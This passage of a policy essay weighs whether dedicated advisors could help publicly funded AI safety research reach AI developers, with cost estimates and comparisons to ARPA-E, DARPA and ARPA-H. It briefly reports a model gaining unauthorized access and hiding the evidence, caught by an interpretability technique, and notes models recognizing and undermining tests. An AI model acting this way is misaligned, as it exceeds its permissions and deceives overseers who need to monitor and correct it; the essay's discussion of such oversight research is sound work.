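5. The advisors' help arrives before the research is obsolete.

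The argument needs all five to be true. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent.

### Whether useful results go unused

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) gives the best support for the claim that good methods go unused. More than 100 people from AI developers, government institutes, universities and civil society contributed to the document, which concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The contributors consider the science on child safety fairly mature. For example, tools for detecting and labeling AI-generated images already exist, and the main barriers are a lack of common standards and slow adoption.

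This evidence is about safety methods in general, many of which came from companies. A public funder's advisor would never have worked on a good filter that one developer built and another ignored. The document gives no count of publicly funded results that go unused, and such a count would be hard to make when companies keep their training methods secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists how to encourage or enforce the adoption of safety measures among the questions that still lack evidence.

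Public research may also be a fairly small part of the work that matters. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers by AI companies and universities and found that a handful of companies produced a disproportionate share of the influential safety research. Those companies can apply their own findings without an advisor.

Some outside research also spreads quickly by itself. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, an essay on how outsiders can influence AI developers, describes one case. In December 2025, researchers in MATS, a fellowship program that pairs newer researchers with experienced mentors, published a method called activation oracles, which trains a language model to describe in words what is happening inside a model. Within months, Anthropic was using a technique based on it to examine its Claude Mythos model. In one test, Mythos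 had gained access it was not supposed to have and was hiding the evidence. The technique described the model's internal activity as "cleanup to avoid detection", though the model's written reasoning did not mention this. Such descriptions can be wrong, but this one gave Anthropic a warning it would otherwise have missed.

The essay credits this success to researchers who found problems that developers could not ignore, and to fellows who later worked with or for the developers. It mentions no go-between. If the best results spread this way, some unused results may be less useful.

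A funder could check this before hiring any advisors. It could pick 20 finished projects, ask five likely users of each whether they had heard of the result, and ask those who had why they weren't using it. One person could do these 100 short interviews in a few weeks.

### Whether a lack of advisors is the reason

Potential users may not adopt a method because they haven't heard of it, because it doesn't fit their systems, or because they understand it and don't want it. An advisor can do a lot about the first two problems but much less about the third.

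There is good evidence that AI security research can fit poorly with practice. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, reports that researchers often assume they can inspect a model and its training data, while infrastructure operators often depend on a model that a vendor controls. For example, a university might build an alarm that reads a model's internal activity, but a power company that rents its model over the internet could not install it. An advisor who interviewed three power companies in the first month could tell the team to design an alarm that needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

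*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on open AI models, describes a similar problem with software. Developers face many safety tools that duplicate one another and often don't work together, which makes safety more expensive to add. An advisor who works with 20 teams would probably notice this, while a research team looking only at its own tool might not.

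The field is also short of people who could do the job. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports a lack of research managers, executives and founders. It says that people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves.

But some people already do parts of an advisor's job. AISI, for example, offers its Alignment Project teams advice from its own researchers. *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, an online guide, lists coaching and startup programs for people who want to found AI safety organizations. Professors who have a free method and don't want to found an organization are most likely to be left out.

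The bigger problem for the argument is that the experts who describe unused methods mostly blame weak incentives. Bengio and colleagues write that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. If a company avoids a test because a bad result would delay a release, explaining the test more clearly won't get the company to run it. Incentives are probably the main obstacle for methods that slow a company down or embarrass it. An advisor could help most with tools that would save staff time, since those are more likely to go unused because they don't fit the company's work or because staff don't know about them.

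### What an advisor can do without power over developers

ARPA-E's advisors have no power over their teams' customers either. They can't make a utility buy a transformer, but they can find out what evidence the utility would need before buying one and help the team produce it.

The same approach could work for safety methods that are too expensive or too hard to install. For example, the invented monitor described earlier would cost a large developer $50 million a year, or about $5 million if it checked only the riskiest traffic. An advisor might learn from two developers that they would pay no more than $10 million. The team would then know that developing the cheaper version is more promising than making the full monitor slightly more accurate. The proceedings of the Columbia Convening likewise treat lowering barriers to installing safety measures as useful alongside regulation.

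AI developers' secrecy makes an advisor's work harder than it is in energy. A utility will usually explain why it rejected a device, but an AI company may not want to say how it monitors its models or what it has already tried. The advisor could sign a confidentiality agreement, but could then pass on little of what the company said. The research team might hear only that it should work on speed rather than accuracy. A public agency would also need legal protection for what companies told it, like the protection ARPA-E has for its T2M plans.

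Companies now develop most of the important parts of the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, so a university team often can't test its method on the systems it is meant for. An advisor could negotiate an agreement under which the team hands over its code, the developer's staff run it on an unreleased model, and the team gets back only a few agreed scores. The advisor could then reuse the agreement for other teams. The team would have to trust the developer to run the test properly and report the scores honestly, so the arrangement would suit a tool that the developer might want better than a test that it might fail.

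AI agents can now do much of the engineering needed to fit a method into somebody else's software. An agent could do much of the work of moving a group's tests to Inspect, for example. But an agent working for a university can't get the university's staff a meeting with a developer's head of safety, or persuade the company to share an unreleased model. As agents do more of the engineering, gaining access and building trust make up more of the work worth paying a person to do.

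Cheaper engineering also weakens the case for advisors in one respect. An AI developer's own agents can rebuild a published method from the paper, so a company that wants the method doesn't need an advisor's help. Advisors could then help only with methods that companies don't know about, can't judge or don't much want.

Organizations that use AI could also adopt safety research, alongside the companies that build the most advanced models. *The Factory Gate Fallacy*, an essay on where AI safety skills are needed, argues that such organizations need these skills too. Hospitals, banks and government departments have to decide whether a system is reliable enough for a particular job. There are many more of them than leading developers, and they have fewer secrets about how AI models work. An advisor who can't interest any large developer in a test might still find a hospital group to try it.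 This doesn't help with training methods, which only the companies that train models can use.

Some methods, such as ARIA's gatekeeper, need an agreement among companies or governments, which no advisor could arrange. An advisor could help most with such a method by taking the evidence to a regulator or a standards body.

### Public pay and conflicts of interest

AISI has shown that governments can hire people with the right background. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also offers them early access to the leading models, which money can't easily buy.

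The evidence from the United States is less encouraging. Congress let the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a medical version of DARPA that began work in 2022, pay its staff up to $400,000, the president's salary. That is far more than an ARPA-E advisor can earn. ARPA-H officials still said that higher private salaries made hiring difficult, according to *Biomedical Research* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. By July 2024, ten of ARPA-H's 66 scientific staff had received a recruitment incentive or an advanced rate of pay, but the agency had not checked whether these incentives worked.

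An advisor doesn't have to be someone AI companies are competing to hire, though. 80,000 Hours notes that good research managers often don't need to be great researchers, and that experience managing projects or people can be enough. An advisor needs to understand the research well enough to explain it, but someone who has spent ten years selling security software to banks might do the job better than a leading scientist, and for a lower salary.

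Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. An advisor with contacts at an AI developer has probably worked for one and may still own its shares. The agency can require advisors to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer. But if only five developers could use a training method, an advisor who can't deal with one of them loses a fifth of the potential users. Rules also can't prevent advisors from hoping for a job at one of the other four, and fixed terms of about three years, like those at ARPA-E, would keep them thinking about their next job.

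The program's own funding can create a similar problem. OpenAI, which provided roughly a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, says its grant doesn't influence how the project chooses research. Even if that is right, an advisor would keep making recommendations after the projects were chosen. An advisor whose salary depended partly on a developer might hesitate to tell a team that its most useful product would be a test the developer was likely to fail.

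In the United States, political independence may be the more urgent concern. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would be a natural place for advisors because it already has agreements with the main developers. But its director, Chris Fall, left in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news website The Information).

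The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the U.S. center for AI safety had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026; ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). The ABC News version describes the center as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research.

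None of these reports shows that politics has changed a test result. But a developer would want to know who could see its secrets before sharing them with an advisor, and a researcher would want to know that an unwelcome finding would still be made public. ARPA-E has a separate budget and a director who reports directly to a cabinet secretary, and the United States has no such agency for AI safety. One could give both the developer and the researcher somewhat better assurances, though the president could still replace its director.

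### Whether the help comes in time

Activation oracles were in use on a leading model within months of publication. In a three-year ARPA-E award, the advisor looks hardest for the next funder near the end. On that timetable, many AI methods would be out of date before the advisor started contacting potential funders. ARIA's gatekeeper award was outdated before its main work began.

An advisor for AI safety would therefore have to do the most work at the beginning. In a one-year project, for example, the team and advisor might interview five possible users before the award starts, give one of them a rough version in month three, and have that user run it independently by month six. If nobody wanted to try it by then, the program director could change the project while half the money remained.

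The advisor also has to be in place before the project starts. At ARPA-H, interviews alone for people applying to run programs take two to three months. An agency that began hiring advisors after choosing its research teams could lose much of the first year, so it would do better to keep a few permanent advisors and move them from one program to the next.

Advisors' knowledge of users should stay useful longer than any particular method. A developer may replace its models every few months, but the people who approve a new safety test, and the evidence they ask for, probably change more slowly. Advisors can also tell researchers what users are learning. Bengio and colleagues report that models' ability to undermine tests, for example by recognizing that they are being tested, is now a major problem in practice. A team designing a test that works only if the model doesn't recognize it needs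 to know this in its first month, and a company's testing staff may know it well before anyone publishes it.

According to Bengio and colleagues, developers already use AI to automate major parts of their safety work and oversight. If that makes research much faster, the window could shrink further, and an advisor who meets each team once a month could become the slowest part of the process.

### DARPA's embedded entrepreneurs

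Two other American agencies have tried something similar to ARPA-E's approach. DARPA says its Embedded Entrepreneurship Initiative (EEI) gives research teams an average of $310,000 each to hire an experienced entrepreneur or executive for one to two years. The teams also get mentors and introductions to investors and companies.

The main difference from ARPA-E is that the entrepreneur works for the team. This person can spend all week on one technology and has no reason to report the team's weaknesses to the funder. However, an agency's advisor can carry lessons from one team to another, which the entrepreneur can't. DARPA relies on others for that. In 2021 it brought in IQT Emerge, part of an organization that connects startups with the national security agencies, to provide business advice and contacts with early-stage investors (DARPA, 2021).

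DARPA's web page on the office that runs the initiative, *Commercial Strategy Office*, reports $1.24 billion of private investment in 146 funding rounds since 2018, an average of about $8.5 million a round. DARPA (2024) had already credited the initiative with helping teams raise more than $1 billion since 2022. If both figures are right, less than $240 million was raised in all the other years combined. That seems low and suggests that DARPA counted differently each time.

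Neither figure has a comparison group, and one is essential because DARPA's program managers nominate teams whose technology is already meeting or exceeding its goals. DARPA's examples also lack a comparison. Embody, which makes a product for repairing tendons, raised $9.3 million and won regulatory clearance, but DARPA doesn't show what the entrepreneur contributed. The case of Beta Hatch, an insect farming company, is more specific. With the initiative's help, it hired a head of business development and sold its production in advance through 2021.

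Before the initiative began, GAO recommended that DARPA regularly assess its strategies for moving technology into use, but the Defense Department did not agree to do so. Those assessments might have produced better evidence. DARPA has kept the initiative, and a newer call for proposals still offers to pay for embedded entrepreneurs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA opens solicitation to commercialize agency-funded defense technologies*.

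DARPA also uses volunteers, called Gratuitous Service Advisors, for short tasks such as studying competitors or licensing. Volunteers would be a cheap way to help AI safety teams, but the best-informed would probably work for AI developers, and they would learn about new tests before anyone else.

### ARPA-H's transition staff

ARPA-H is closer to ARPA-E's model because its advisors work for the agency. Its Office of Commercialization, formerly the Project Accelerator Transition Innovation Office, has specialists in investment, regulation, patents and getting insurers to pay for treatments. *DBWA Accelerating Program Transition* (2025), a presentation by the office, tells teams to "work backwards" from where a technology might go after ARPA-H funding ends.

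Every ARPA-H project has to answer four questions: who needs the technology, who will adopt it, who will pay for it, and how it will reach people. The questions are separate because a patient needs a treatment, a hospital adopts it and an insurer pays. AI safety is similarly divided, since the public may need a test, a developer has to run it, and a government or charity may have to pay for its upkeep. ARPA-E's model fits AI safety less well because a utility that buys a transformer needs it, installs it and pays for it.

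ARPA-H also states that it measures success by technologies adopted, companies started, or medical advances that reach patients, rather than by journal articles or patents. That would be a sensible rule for AI safety, where counting papers is easier than finding out whether anyone uses the research. But ARPA-H gives no totals for these outcomes and is only about four years old, so its results can't yet show whether the advisors work.

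ARPA-H can also make agreements with nonprofits that deal with companies and universities on its behalf. In its announcement of these agreements, ARPA-H gives speed and flexibility as the main advantages. An AI safety funder could use a nonprofit to hire advisors faster and perhaps pay them more, but it would have to check both the nonprofit's donors and the advisors' finances for conflicts of interest.

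### Proposals for such a role in AI safety

Nobody appears to have proposed ARPA-E-style advisors for publicly funded AI safety research. Several people have proposed something close.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it directly advise leading AI companies and senior officials. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* also proposes a government-industry consortium to build and deploy technology for verifying claims about AI systems. The consortium would do some of an advisor's work by giving researchers test equipment and involving users from the start. But nobody in it would be responsible for following one university team from its award to its first user.

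Other proposals cover only one side of the job. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) argues for more research on testing and securing AI systems, which would do more to produce methods than to get them adopted. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. These evaluators would be embedded with the users of safety methods instead of the researchers. They would know what tools a company lacked, so they could be excellent contacts for an advisor if the company let them talk.

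Nonprofits have roles for people who want to start something new. GovAI, an AI policy research organization, has advertised for an entrepreneur-in-residence. The online proposal *Founder in Residence* suggests bringing in talented people to work on specific projects that could become new organizations, partly because the AI safety field "has lots of ideas but is bad at execution". Both roles are for founders looking for an idea, whereas an ARPA-E advisor starts with a research team that may have no founder.

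### What two advisors would have to achieve

Suppose a public agency has $50 million for safety research over three years, enough for 100 projects at an average of $500,000 each. Suppose also that users adopt the results of 10 percent of them. That rate is made up, because nobody knows the real one.

Two advisors at $300,000 a year each, including benefits and travel, would cost $1.8 million over the three years, or 3.6 percent of the budget. The other $48.2 million would fund about 96 projects. The agency loses 3.6 projects, which would have produced 0.36 adopted results on average. The advisors pay for themselves if they make up for that loss:

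break-even adoption rate = current rate ÷ (1 − advisors' share of the budget)

This gives 10 ÷ 0.964, or about 10.4 percent. The advisors have to raise the adoption rate by about 4 percent of its present level, or one extra adopted result in every three programs of this size.

The result depends on the assumptions, but not very much:

| Staffing | Cost over three years | Share of budget | Break-even adoption rate |
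|---|---|---|---|
| Two advisors at $300,000 a year | $1.8 million | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| Two advisors at $600,000 a year | $3.6 million | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| Two advisors at $300,000, and teams spend 5% of their money on outreach | $4.2 million | 8.4% | 10.9% |
| Five advisors at $300,000 a year | $4.5 million | 9.0% | 11.0% |

The last row may be the most realistic. With only two advisors, each would have 48 projects and could give each one less than five days a year. At ARPA-E in 2017, each advisor had about 18 projects. The agency could match that by hiring five advisors, or by keeping two and having them concentrate on the 36 projects that seemed most likely to find a user.

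DARPA's method would cost far more. Providing an entrepreneur for each of the 100 projects, at $310,000 a team, would cost $31 million, or 62 percent of the budget. The price of two advisors would cover entrepreneurs for five or six teams.

These low thresholds allow for a lot of doubt. If the five-step argument has only a one-in-three chance of being right, and the advisors achieve nothing if it is wrong, they would have to raise adoption to about 11.1 percent when it is right. That is still only about one extra adopted result in a program of this size.

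The agency could never prove that it had broken even. By the formula used earlier for ARPA-E, a trial would need about 90,000 projects in each group to detect a rise in the adoption rate from 10 to 10.4 percent. Even if advisors doubled the rate to 20 percent, the trial would need nearly 200 projects in each group, four times as many in total as this program has. The agency would instead have to judge its advisors by asking users what persuaded them.

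### What the sum leaves out

The calculation treats every adopted result as equally valuable, which could lead advisors to favor the wrong research. The easiest way to raise an adoption rate is to steer teams toward things that companies already want. Suppose the advisors in the example raised the rate to 12 percent, so that users adopted about 11.6 of the 96 results. If companies would have developed a quarter of those themselves, only 8.7 would make a difference. If all ten results adopted without advisors would have made a difference, the program would achieve less with advisors, despite its higher adoption rate.

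Companies may be least receptive to the most valuable research, such as a test that shows a popular product is unsafe. An AI safety funder could have its program directors set technical targets first, as ARPA-E does, and then let advisors ask companies how a method should work, but not whether the research should happen. It could also reserve some of its budget for projects with no adoption target, and judge advisors partly by how many unwelcome tests reached auditors or regulators.

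Adoption could even do harm if only some companies take part. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom)*, where P(doom) is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, argues that cautious companies adopt outside safety research and slow down while reckless ones ignore it and pull ahead, leaving a more reckless company in the lead. This would happen only if the research slowed its users down. Some methods would, but a tool like Inspect saves its users work. The essay also assumes that policy stays weak. Where the danger is real, advisors should try to get a method into standards or audits that cover every company before offering it to the most careful one.

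The sum also omits some benefits. An advisor who learns early that nobody could use a method can save most of a project's money, and one who hears the same complaint from several companies can warn every team. Advisors could also save users time. If 96 teams each asked five developers for an hour-long meeting, the companies would receive 480 requests and probably ignore most of them. An advisor could instead bring each company the three or four results most relevant to it.

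Finally, the calculation compares the advisors with 3.6 additional research projects of average value, but the agency could spend the $1.8 million on something better. At the rates assumed earlier for a tool like Inspect, that money would pay four engineers to maintain existing safety software for 18 months. If a widely used tool were about to lose its maintainers, funding those engineers would probably be a better choice than funding the advisors.
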